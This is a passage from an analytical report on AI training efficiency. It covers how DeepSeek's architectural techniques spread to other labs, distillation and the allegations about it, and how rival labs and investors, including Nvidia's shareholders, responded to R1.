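Distillation and synthetic data probably account for some of the largest gains. The most efficient small model in the study is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10²¹·⁴ FLOP. Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left on the larger model's outputs. The compute figure covers only the retraining. Microsoft trained its small Phi models on text generated by other companies' larger models. This reliance on larger models may explain much of the two companies' multipliers of about 60. The savings are real for a customer who wants a small model, but a lab can't use these methods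 to build the first strong model.

Some developers may also have trained their models to do well on particular benchmarks. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with a set of hard mathematics problems, the spread within companies grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, and they think some developers targeted mathematics. A model trained heavily on similar problems will look very efficient on that benchmark, while the same company's translation or conversation model will look wasteful. Neither result is much evidence of how well the company uses its chips.

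How the study counts compute adds to the spread. Most of the models are modified versions of a smaller number of base models, and a modified version usually inherits its base model's count of training tokens. If extra training raises the modified version's score, the improvement appears as efficiency. The periods are also nine to twelve months long, so a model from the end of a period benefits from progress that the period effect doesn't capture.

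Waste probably doesn't explain most of a 41-fold gap inside one company. The engineers who trained the less efficient model could usually ask their colleagues how they trained the more efficient one, and would have had good reason to copy a method worth even a factor of two. A smaller part of the gap could still be waste, since teams in a large company may compete or use different software. To measure that part, researchers would need pairs of models that one company trained at the same time for the same purpose, with full records of the compute that went into their training data.

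## How fast do efficiency gains spread between labs?

Engineers at rival companies can learn from each other's papers and open-weight models. The table shows when labs copied some techniques this way, most of which came from DeepSeek. Hyper-connections, invented by researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance, give a model several parallel channels for passing information from layer to layer.

The third column lists an early large model from another lab that used the technique. A smaller or less well-known model may have used it sooner, so the lags are upper limits.

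| Technique | First shown or published | Early use by another lab | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | Experimental V3.2, September 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-5, February 2026 | 5 months |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath, February 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, September 2024 | 7 months |
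| V3's overall design | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek's version of hyper-connections | DeepSeek paper, December 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, August 2026 | 8 months |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 months |
| Hyper-connections | ByteDance paper, September 2024 | DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 | 19 months |

How quickly a technique spreads depends partly on when a lab can use it. A lab can add sparse attention or reasoning training to a model it has already pretrained. But labs usually choose the attention design and mixture-of-experts layout before pretraining starts, so a lab that reads about a better design has to wait for its next large run.

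Latent attention also got little publicity at first. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that V3's design came into wide use only after R1 made DeepSeek famous. Interest then grew quickly. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites two papers from February 2025, the month after R1's release, on adding latent attention to models other labs had already trained.

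### How other labs adapted V3's design

Moonshot took over V3's design almost whole. Shaowei Liu, an engineer there, wrote soon after K2's release that the company had tested many alternatives before training, and that none beat V3's design. Moonshot was already switching to Muon and building a larger model, so it did not want to risk an untested architecture as well. It made four adjustments:

- It used 384 experts per layer instead of 256, because adding experts lowered the prediction error even when each token used the same number of parameters.
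- It used 64 attention heads instead of 128.
- It made only the first layer dense, instead of the first three.
- It removed the grouping of experts that restricts where V3's router can send a token.

With the extra experts, each chip reads about 2.5 gigabytes more parameters at every generation step. Halving the number of heads saves about 5 gigabytes, and Moonshot found that this increased the prediction error only slightly. Liu calculated that K2 would cost no more to run than V3, although it has one and a half times as many parameters.

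Later models copied from both DeepSeek and Moonshot. South Korea's SK Telecom released A.X K2 in August 2026. Like DeepSeek's V3, it has 61 layers, with 256 routed experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, and activates eight of those experts per token. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) credits Moonshot's findings for the choice of 64 attention heads. Small experts have spread even more widely. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), V3, Moonshot's K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 share what is now the most common design for large mixture-of-experts models, and small experts are part of it.

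Companies don't always acknowledge where a design came from. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, a count of the designs in published models, lists Mistral Large 3 as using latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) describes the model as the company's first mixture of experts since Mixtral but does not mention DeepSeek.

Z.ai had more trouble with latent attention. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that when the company trained test models with Muon, latent attention did worse than grouped-query attention with eight sets of keys and values. Latent attention scored 48.9 per cent on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 53.3 for grouped-query attention. On the HumanEval programming test, it scored 33.5 compared with 38.5. Muon was treating the parameters of all the heads as a single matrix. When Z.ai applied it to each head separately,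 latent attention's scores rose to 51.8 and 36.7, and the company judged the two kinds of attention equally good overall.

Z.ai also found that DeepSeek had chosen V3's number of attention heads to suit the H800, and that this number suited other chips poorly. Z.ai used a third fewer heads and made each one larger. The published version of latent attention did not suit every optimiser or chip, so a lab that considered it in 2024 and kept grouped-query attention may have made a reasonable decision.

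Z.ai needed much less training to adopt sparse attention than DeepSeek had needed to develop it. After switching it on, DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 944 billion tokens, while Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 20 billion. GLM-5's score rose from 79.7 to 86.0 on one test of questions about 128,000-token documents and fell from 66.3 to 63.0 on another. Z.ai estimates that sparse attention cuts the computation for attention in long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

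Z.ai still had to find out whether sparse attention was the best choice. It tested four other ways to reduce the compute that attention needs on a 9-billion-parameter model, and trained at least three of these versions on 190 billion tokens each. These tests probably used more compute than adapting GLM-5 to sparse attention. All four methods made the model less accurate at finding details in long texts.

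### Hyper-connections

In an ordinary transformer, each part of a layer adds its output to the signal it received and passes on the sum. ByteDance's researchers replaced this single signal with several parallel ones, which the rows of a matrix X represent. The rule for passing information on is

Xₗ₊₁ = BXₗ + CF(AXₗ).

F is the calculation that part l of the network performs. A controls how that part reads from the parallel signals, B mixes the signals, and C controls how the result is written back to them. With one signal and A, B and C all equal to 1, the formula describes an ordinary transformer.

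DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many layers of this kind. V4-Pro has 61 layers with two parts each, so it applies the formula about 120 times. If B enlarged the signal by 5 per cent each time, the signal would end up about 350 times as large. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the remedy, which is to require that B has no negative entries and that each row and column adds up to 1, so that mixing can't amplify the signal. So ByteDance's idea took 19 months to reach V4 partly because it needed more work before DeepSeek could use it in a large model.

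Other researchers have since questioned how much of DeepSeek's version is necessary. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, compared designs in models with 15 billion parameters. The ordinary design had a prediction error of 1.678, DeepSeek's version 1.659, and a version with no mixing 1.660. Tencent had already left out the mixing in a preview of its Hy4 model. In the paper's tests, DeepSeek's version made training 7 to 27 per cent slower, mostly because the chips had to move more data. A lab could reasonably decide the gain was too small to justify the slowdown.

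### What closed labs' silence hides

Raschka's count covers 138 models. Latent attention appears in 36 of them, of which developers other than DeepSeek released 30. Those developers also account for 13 of the 14 models with DeepSeek's sparse attention. But 96 models use grouped-query attention or a close relative, including recent open-weight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. (Raschka counts each version of a model separately, so companies that release many versions have more influence on the totals.)

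A rich lab might do without latent attention because it can get about the same memory saving another way, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open in October 2026. According to Raschka's entry in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, only 16 of the model's 62 layers look back over the whole conversation, while the other 46 use a short window of recent text, so their cache stops growing. If every layer stores the same amount per token, the cache grows by about 66 kilobytes per token in a long conversation, compared with 70 for V3.

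These open-weight models don't show what the same companies use in their closed ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could have adopted DeepSeek's techniques within weeks, or they could already have had something better. The table can't include such cases, so it probably makes copying look slower than it is. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the essentials of o1 about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If the rumour is true, there was no public record of the fastest known case of copying when it happened.

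Companies also say little about the Chinese models they use. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies refer to Chinese open-weight models in their papers, but American patents hardly ever mention Qwen or DeepSeek, while often naming Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. Jin and colleagues think legal and political caution explains the difference. The study covers only the use of whole models, but the same caution could lead companies not to disclose techniques they borrow.

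### How ideas reach other labs

Efficiency gains are easiest to trace when they spread through papers, trained parameters and code. Moonshot used the design of DeepSeek's V3. It also followed DeepSeek's method of dividing the work of running a model among chips, which DeepSeek had explained in its technical report and a later talk. Ben Cottier, who has studied the spread of models like GPT-3, argues that a high training cost and unreleased parameters can greatly limit how far a model spreads. Without those barriers, developers have to rely more on keeping their methods secret. DeepSeek had none of these protections for V3, because it kept the training cost low, released the parameters and published its methods.

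Researchers also spread knowledge when they talk to people at other labs or change jobs. Epoch AI notes that some have moved from OpenAI to smaller labs such as Mistral, but others move the other way. The richest labs can pay the most: junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The knowledge they carry may therefore help the leading labs more than their followers.

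A lab can also learn from another lab's success that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once one had done it. Its example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the outline of DeepMind's design. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 per cent for AlphaFold 2, and took roughly half as much compute to train.

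R1 is a similar case. DeepSeek released it 130 days after o1-preview, although OpenAI had kept its method private. But DeepSeek already had part of R1's method, having published GRPO seven months before o1-preview appeared. OpenAI had presumably also finished o1 some time before announcing it. The four-month lag is therefore only the time between releases, and the work behind R1 took longer.

### Can compute-poor labs keep up?

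Epoch AI asked in April 2026 whether labs with less compute could make up for their tenfold disadvantage with greater efficiency. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax together. Epoch AI argues that an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one. Suppose one lab has 100 units of compute and another has 10, and both adopt a technique with a compute multiplier of 3. They can now do what previously took 300 and 30 units, so the gap is still tenfold.

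Discovering improvements faster than its rivals is the only one of Epoch AI's three routes that could take a compute-poor lab past the frontier. A shortage of compute may encourage a lab to try risky ideas, while a rich lab has more to lose from a failed run, as Meta's cautious design for Llama 3 suggests. But rich labs can run more experiments and have at least as much talent. Some discoveries, such as the transformer, also save proportionally more compute in larger runs. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, the study of scaling, and reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore expects richer labs to find improvements at least as fast as poorer ones.

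The second route is to copy the leaders' discoveries. This saves on research, but the follower still has to work out the details and then train a new model, perhaps for three months, while the leaders continue to improve. Z.ai and MiniMax still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI also cites an economic study in which a 10 per cent rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3 per cent. A benefit of that size doesn't suggest that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. Rich labs can also copy poorer ones, especially those that publish their models.

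The third route is to use the leaders' models, mainly by training on text those models generate, which is called distillation. Epoch AI considers this the most promising route because a compute-poor lab benefits from a stronger model without paying to develop it. It guesses that distillation could shrink a tenfold gap by a factor of several but not close it.

For most of the techniques in the table, DeepSeek's head start was short. If a technique with a multiplier of 3 takes rivals seven months to copy, it narrows a tenfold compute gap to about 3.3-fold for those seven months. The gap then returns to tenfold unless the compute-poor lab has found another improvement. To keep up, that lab would have to keep making large discoveries that its rivals had missed.

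A constant gap in compute could still matter less over time. Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue that the extra capability a lab gets from more compute will shrink until modestly funded models come close to the best ones (summarised in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2026). Suppose that ten times as much compute cuts avoidable prediction error by 30 per cent, and that the richer lab has ten times the poorer lab's compute. If the poorer lab's error is 1, the richer lab's is 0.7, a difference of 0.3. After both labs increase their compute tenfold, their errors are 0.7 and 0.49, a difference of 0.21. But models with similar prediction errors can still differ greatly in what they can do, so the capability gap need not shrink at the same rate.

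### Distillation

In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, but did not publish it. DeepSeek acknowledges only that V3's training data accidentally included some of those outputs, from web pages. Anthropic, which like OpenAI competes with the labs it accuses, later accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude.

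Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude through the copying Anthropic alleges. This assumes 10 million exchanges, the minimum implied by Anthropic's accusation, with about 10,000 tokens in each, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests. Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens of examples to pass much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models.

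Some people look for signs of distillation by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. Their results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how strong this evidence is, since others have suggested that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. The web also contains so much AI-written text that a model can pick up another model's phrasing by accident.

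DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 are the clearest evidence of savings. DeepSeek made them by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on examples from R1. The scores below are percentages, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
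| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach the same scores by a factor of several on GPQA and at least a hundred on MATH. This large difference suggests that the savings on one benchmark are a poor guide to the savings on a generally capable model.

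The savings appear smaller on broader tests. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was one of several methods its developers used, so it can account for at most that sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5's only about 56 per cent of the time, though mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests.

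Distillation has limits as a way to catch up. In the table, the smallest models lose much of the teacher's ability, especially on AIME. Distilled models may also do better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on other tasks. Leading labs can withhold their best models or sell them only to selected customers. Lambert adds that reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, so a follower still has to build that system.

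Savings from distillation are not evidence that the richer lab missed anything. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens once takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost about $1,300 at V3's speed and $2 per chip-hour. That price is possible only because R1 already existed. The first lab to reach a given level has no stronger model to learn from, so it can't save money this way. It would have missed a gain only if it failed to use its own models to make cheaper ones, and OpenAI's mini models show that OpenAI does use its models this way.

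This affects some of DeepSeek's gains more than others. The gain from small experts doesn't depend on a rival's model, because DeepSeek trained both designs on the same data in the comparison that gave a compute multiplier of about 2.5. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have trained R1 to imitate it. But answers from OpenAI's models may have made V3's pretraining data more useful. They could explain part of V3's lead over Llama 3.1 405B in mathematics and programming, though nobody has measured how much.

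## How did rival labs and investors respond?

Microsoft and Meta reported their quarterly results on 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release, and their chief executives had to answer investors' questions about DeepSeek. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also commented that week. None of the four companies announced that it would buy fewer chips, but their leaders differed on how much they thought they could learn from DeepSeek.

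### What rivals said about DeepSeek's methods

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the clearest admission that a rival lab could learn from DeepSeek. The Stack quotes him as saying that DeepSeek had done "a number of novel things" that Meta was "still digesting", and that Meta hoped to use some of its advances. Because the remark was unflattering to Meta, it is more credible than a claim to have known everything already. It is also consistent with Meta's choice of a dense design for Llama 3.

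Zuckerberg did not name the techniques in his remark, so it is hard to say how many Meta had overlooked. DeepSeek had published its use of small experts a year earlier and latent attention eight months earlier, which gave Meta time to test both. But Meta had only had a month to study V3's 8-bit training and nine days to study R1.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told analysts that Microsoft had seen significant efficiency gains in training and inference "for years now" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He also said that DeepSeek had "some real innovations" (CRN, *Microsoft Q2 2025 Earnings*). Both statements can be true, since a company can improve steadily and still lack a particular technique. Microsoft had little reason to play DeepSeek down, because it rents out computing power and was already offering R1 to its cloud customers.

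Amodei, whose essay presents V3 as part of a long fall in costs, told ChinaTalk that in some weeks Anthropic makes inference about 20 per cent more efficient. Five such weeks in a year would compound to a 2.5-fold gain. He also said that Anthropic had noticed "quite early" that a lab could train a model in ways that get around slow links between chips. Anthropic therefore seems to have known that slow links, the H800's main weakness, were manageable, although it had no need to work around them.

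Google's position was similar. At an event in Paris in February, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, praised DeepSeek's work as perhaps the best he had seen from China, but said it relied on known techniques, many of them from Google. Google's papers on mixtures of experts support part of this claim.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said less about methods. On 27 January he called R1 impressive for its price and said that computing power mattered more than ever to OpenAI's plans, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). Four days later he predicted that OpenAI would stay ahead but keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years". He was conceding that competitors had come closer, but they could have done so without finding anything OpenAI had missed.

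### Release dates and prices

Altman also promised to "pull up some releases", in a post reproduced by NDTV (2025). OpenAI released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, keeping to a schedule it had set before R1 came out. It had previewed the model in December, and on 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman wrote that o3-mini was final and would ship in about two weeks, according to Windows Central (2025).

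DeepSeek may have influenced the price of OpenAI's o3-mini. OpenAI charged $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to the programmer Simon Willison. *Reasoning in High Gear* reports that the model's predecessor, o1-mini, had cost $3 and $12, so the new price was 63 per cent lower. It was still twice what DeepSeek charged for R1. Altman's post of 17 January gave no price, so OpenAI could have set it after seeing R1. However, OpenAI (2025) says in its announcement of o3-mini that it had cut its price per token by 95 per cent since launching GPT-4 in 2023, so a large cut was normal for the company.

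A lower price also doesn't show that OpenAI's costs had just fallen. Obsolete's *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies* infers from Amodei's essay that if DeepSeek's savings were what ordinary progress would predict, American labs had probably made similar savings and kept them as profit. On this view, DeepSeek forced its rivals to pass their savings on to customers but taught them little about efficiency. Anthropic either did not feel the same pressure or resisted it, since its next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February at the same price per token as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

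### Visible reasoning and open weights

The change that DeepSeek most plausibly caused was OpenAI's decision to show users more of its models' reasoning. R1 shows its full reasoning, whereas OpenAI's models had shown only a high-level overview. In early February, about a week after launching o3-mini, OpenAI began to display a more detailed version. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that OpenAI had hidden the reasoning to keep rivals from learning from it.

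Amodei suspects that visible reasoning was one of the main reasons R1 attracted so much attention. He wrongly calls R1 the first model to show its reasoning; Google and Alibaba had released models that did so in late 2024. But he is right that showing the reasoning is a user interface choice. OpenAI could have made that choice at any time, so its change of mind is not evidence about how efficiently it trained its models.

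OpenAI also reconsidered its policy on openness. In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 31 January, Altman said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He also said that some colleagues disagreed and that changing the strategy was not OpenAI's highest priority (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'*, 2025). In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. DeepSeek probably contributed to this decision, though Meta, Mistral and Alibaba had been releasing strong open-weight models for much longer.

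In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) also counts Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron among the open-weight models that American companies released after R1. Both families predate R1, so R1 can't be why Google and Nvidia started them.

### Spending plans

Meta had said the week before its results that it would invest $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres. When analysts asked whether DeepSeek had made this spending unnecessary, Zuckerberg said it was too early to tell, but he would bet that infrastructure would be a major advantage, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that he expected Meta to spend hundreds of billions of dollars over time, while imitating and improving on its competitors' best technology. Microsoft kept its plan to spend $80 billion in a year. On 4 February, Google's parent company,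 Alphabet, announced that it would invest about $75 billion in 2025, well above its 2024 spending.

These decisions to keep buying chips are very weak evidence of whether a company had missed easy improvements. If Meta had just learned how to train a model with half the compute, it could still want as many chips as before, because each one would produce more. Google could also keep to its plan if it already used equally efficient methods, since the plan would have taken them into account.

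### Why cheaper training can raise spending

Many investors assumed that labs would buy fewer chips if their models needed less compute. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, replied by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total consumption because the lower cost attracts more use. In an essay, Epoch AI also predicted that efficiency would raise spending, but considered the paradox a poor argument for this. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total use. More efficient cars, for example, mostly just save fuel.

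The effect of an efficiency gain depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose customers buy 100 units of AI work, each requiring $1 of compute. A new method with a compute multiplier of 4 cuts the cost per unit to 25 cents, and the lab passes the whole saving on to customers.

| Units customers now buy | Price elasticity of demand | Total spending on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | $50 |
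| 400 | 1 | $100 |
| 800 | 1.5 | $200 |

The elasticity, e, measures how strongly the quantity responds to the price. A compute multiplier of m multiplies total spending by m^(e − 1), so spending rises only if e is greater than 1. Epoch AI gives an equivalent condition, that customers readily replace other purchases with AI when AI gets cheaper. They are most likely to do so if AI can do work that companies now pay people to do.

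Epoch AI's main evidence is that spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era, even as the compute needed to reach a given level of pretraining performance has fallen about threefold a year. This refutes the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, because companies had other reasons to invest, including the success of ChatGPT.

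The history of ordinary computers suggests that the trend may not continue indefinitely. Between 1945 and 2006 the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of more than a trillion. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of GDP even though calculations kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that people already had most of the computing they wanted. It expects AI to avoid this limit for longer because AI may eventually replace a lot of human labour. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP, a hundred times the share now spent on computing hardware. That comparison assumes AI that can do nearly any job, so it can't explain spending in 2025.

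Training runs need a separate argument, since a lab pays for a run once, however many customers it has. In Amodei's illustration, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent. If every further 20 percentage points are worth $200 million to a lab, it will spend $100 million, because the step up from $10 million costs only $90 million. It won't spend $1 billion, because that step costs $900 million.

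If the lab discovers a compute multiplier of 10, its $100 million buys a model that solves 80 per cent of the tasks. Raising its spending to $1 billion would still cost another $900 million and bring in $200 million, so the lab gets a better model but spends the same amount as before. For its budget to grow, the last 20 points must be worth much more than the earlier ones. Amodei believes they are, and he expects spending to rise more because of this belief than because of efficiency itself.

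Spending rose. Meta reported about $72 billion of capital spending for 2025, above the range it had announced in January, and Alphabet reported about $91 billion instead of the planned $75 billion. OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 were roughly triple its 2025 budget. According to Taboga, Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled, from $44 billion in the three months ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

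Use of the models grew even faster. Taboga estimates that OpenRouter customers used 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release and 58 trillion in a week of July 2026, about 110 times as many. Use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew 39-fold, even as their share fell from 64 to 23 per cent. Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. The growth is consistent with that, but better models and agents that use many more tokens per task would have increased demand even if prices had not fallen. The growth does rule out the January 2025 forecast that cheaper models would soon leave the industry with too many chips.

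### Nvidia's fall on 27 January 2025

Nvidia's shares closed at $142.62 on Friday 24 January and at $118.51 the following Monday, according to Athrappully (2025). The 17 per cent fall wiped out about $590 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Shares in Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, which build data centres or equipment for them, each fell at least 8.7 per cent, NBC DFW reports.

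The timing of investors' reaction is odd, because DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier and R1 had been available for a week. Investors may have been slow to understand public facts, and they certainly noticed DeepSeek late. Its app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on 26 January, and *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) shows that American Google searches for DeepSeek peaked on 28 January. If investors noticed December's technical report only because the app topped the download chart, this is a far better example than Evergrande of the late reaction that Yudkowsky described in 2021.

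DeepSeek's claims about R1's quality became more believable to investors during that week, because outsiders had tested the model and large numbers of people had started using it. But the app's popularity gave investors little reason to sell Nvidia, since serving more users takes more chips.

Nvidia's shares may also have fallen because investors took V3's $5.6 million figure as the full cost of developing the model. Bank of America called the figure "misleading", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". Nvidia praised R1 as an example of a model that improves by doing more work when it answers, which takes more chips.

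Later events partly support this explanation. Chip stocks rallied on the Tuesday, according to Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium*. Nvidia, worth about $3.5 trillion before the fall, became the first company worth $4 trillion in July 2025. But the recovery does not prove that the sellers were wrong, because a risk can be real even if the bad outcome never happens.

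Third, investors may reasonably have lowered their expectations of chip demand. Fortune (2025) argued that selling is rational when news could disprove the assumptions behind an investment. The change in expectations need not have been extreme. In the first row of the table above, a compute multiplier of 4 halves spending. If investors saw a one-in-three chance that this would halve Nvidia's value, its shares should have fallen by 17 per cent. The weakness of this explanation is that training had been getting cheaper for years, and investors who knew that should already have allowed for most of the drop in cost.

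### Comparisons with other releases

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which covers 29 releases of leading models, finds that shares with high exposure to AI generally do better than others in the days around a release. The January fall looks unusual against that pattern. The study's list has separate entries for R1's launch on 20 January and for the day a week later when the American market reacted.

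Taboga compares R1 with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was also close to the best American models but was sold at frontier prices, with no claim that its training was unusually cheap. The table shows how share prices and indices changed around each release.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
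| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Z.ai | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |

After R1, investors mainly sold shares in companies that supply computing power. After K3, the largest losses in the table were at two Chinese labs that compete directly with Moonshot. This suggests that Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025 because of the claim of low cost, rather than because another strong Chinese model had arrived. The comparison doesn't show whether investors interpreted the claim correctly. Taboga also warns that these are raw price changes. Companies were reporting their results in both periods, and the second included renewed fighting between the US and Iran.

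Zhao's preliminary study removes some of this noise. It estimates each share's expected return from the movement of the whole market and the typical returns of small companies and of companies with low share prices relative to their assets. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. From 21 to 28 January, AI developers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6 per cent.

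Companies that might use AI did better. Zhao counted how often they had mentioned generative AI in calls with investors during 2023 and 2024, and those that had mentioned it more gained 1.2 per cent relative to the others. That was about $200 billion across 733 companies, roughly a third of what Nvidia lost in a day, and the gain did not reverse over the following month. Investors seem to have expected some of the industry's profits to move from suppliers to users, rather than simply panicking. But the two groups' returns are averages over six trading days that included the start of a new American presidency, and Zhao's checks for political effects can't rule out every other cause.

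### Why share prices can't show what labs missed

A share price reflects the profits investors expect. Nvidia's shares should therefore fall on any news that lowers expected demand for its chips, no matter who discovered the more efficient method. They could fall even if every American lab had been secretly using DeepSeek's techniques for a year, because investors would be learning about them for the first time.

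The share prices of the labs' owners are also a poor guide to whether the labs missed easy improvements. Meta had publicly chosen a less efficient design, and its chief executive would soon say it had things to learn from DeepSeek, yet its shares rose by 1.9 per cent. Alphabet's fell by 4.2 per cent, although Google had been building mixture-of-experts models since 2017. Investors may have thought that cheap models would help Meta, which gives its models away and earns its money from advertising, but threaten Google's search business. They could have thought so regardless of which company had the better training methods.

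## Did the gains outrun the normal pace, or move the frontier suddenly?

A lab can make a given level of ability cheaper without raising the highest level anyone has reached. DeepSeek made models cheaper to train, so the first thing to check is whether its savings were larger than the usual fall in cost. Whether the frontier moved depends on what the leading labs were doing at the time and how much they would gain from the same methods.

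### Amodei's calculation

Amodei argued in January 2025 that the cost of training DeepSeek's V3 fit the existing decline in training costs. He guessed that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost three to four times less by then. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in compute, which doubles the expected saving, so V3 could normally cost eight times less. V3's final run probably cost 4 to 9 times less than Sonnet's, and Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was on the trend at best.

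The yearly rate is Amodei's least documented input. He starts from a 2020 paper by his team, which found a 1.68-fold improvement a year, and says progress has probably sped up since. His fourfold rate also seems to include gains from cheaper hardware, which should not apply to V3 because DeepSeek trained it on a variant of a chip American labs already used. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes cites an estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 30 per cent a year. Removing that growth from Amodei's rate leaves about 3.1-fold a year.

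Byrnes thinks even a fourfold gain per year is too high as a long-run average, because it would multiply to 16,000 over seven years. He checks this against nanochat, Karpathy's program for training a small language model, which can match GPT-2's performance for about $73. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold over seven years, or 2.5-fold a year on average. Byrnes attributes roughly a factor of six to hardware, which leaves about 1.9-fold a year for methods and data. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Amodei was guessing the rate in 2025, not the average since 2019.

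Amodei also allowed too much time. He assumed a full year of progress to get his eightfold figure, but by his own account Anthropic trained Sonnet 7 to 10 months before DeepSeek trained V3. At a fourfold gain per year, 7 to 10 months gives a 2.2- to 3.2-fold saving, or 4.5- to 6.3-fold after doubling for V3's lower quality.

The result depends most on that doubling. Amodei says Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding, which Anthropic could judge from its own tests. *Anthropic CEO*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, objects that he compared V3's coding with an updated Sonnet from October 2024 but counted the months from the original. If so, he held DeepSeek to a higher standard without shortening the time it had to meet it. The objection is weaker if the update only added later training to the same base model, since most of the cost would still date from early 2024.

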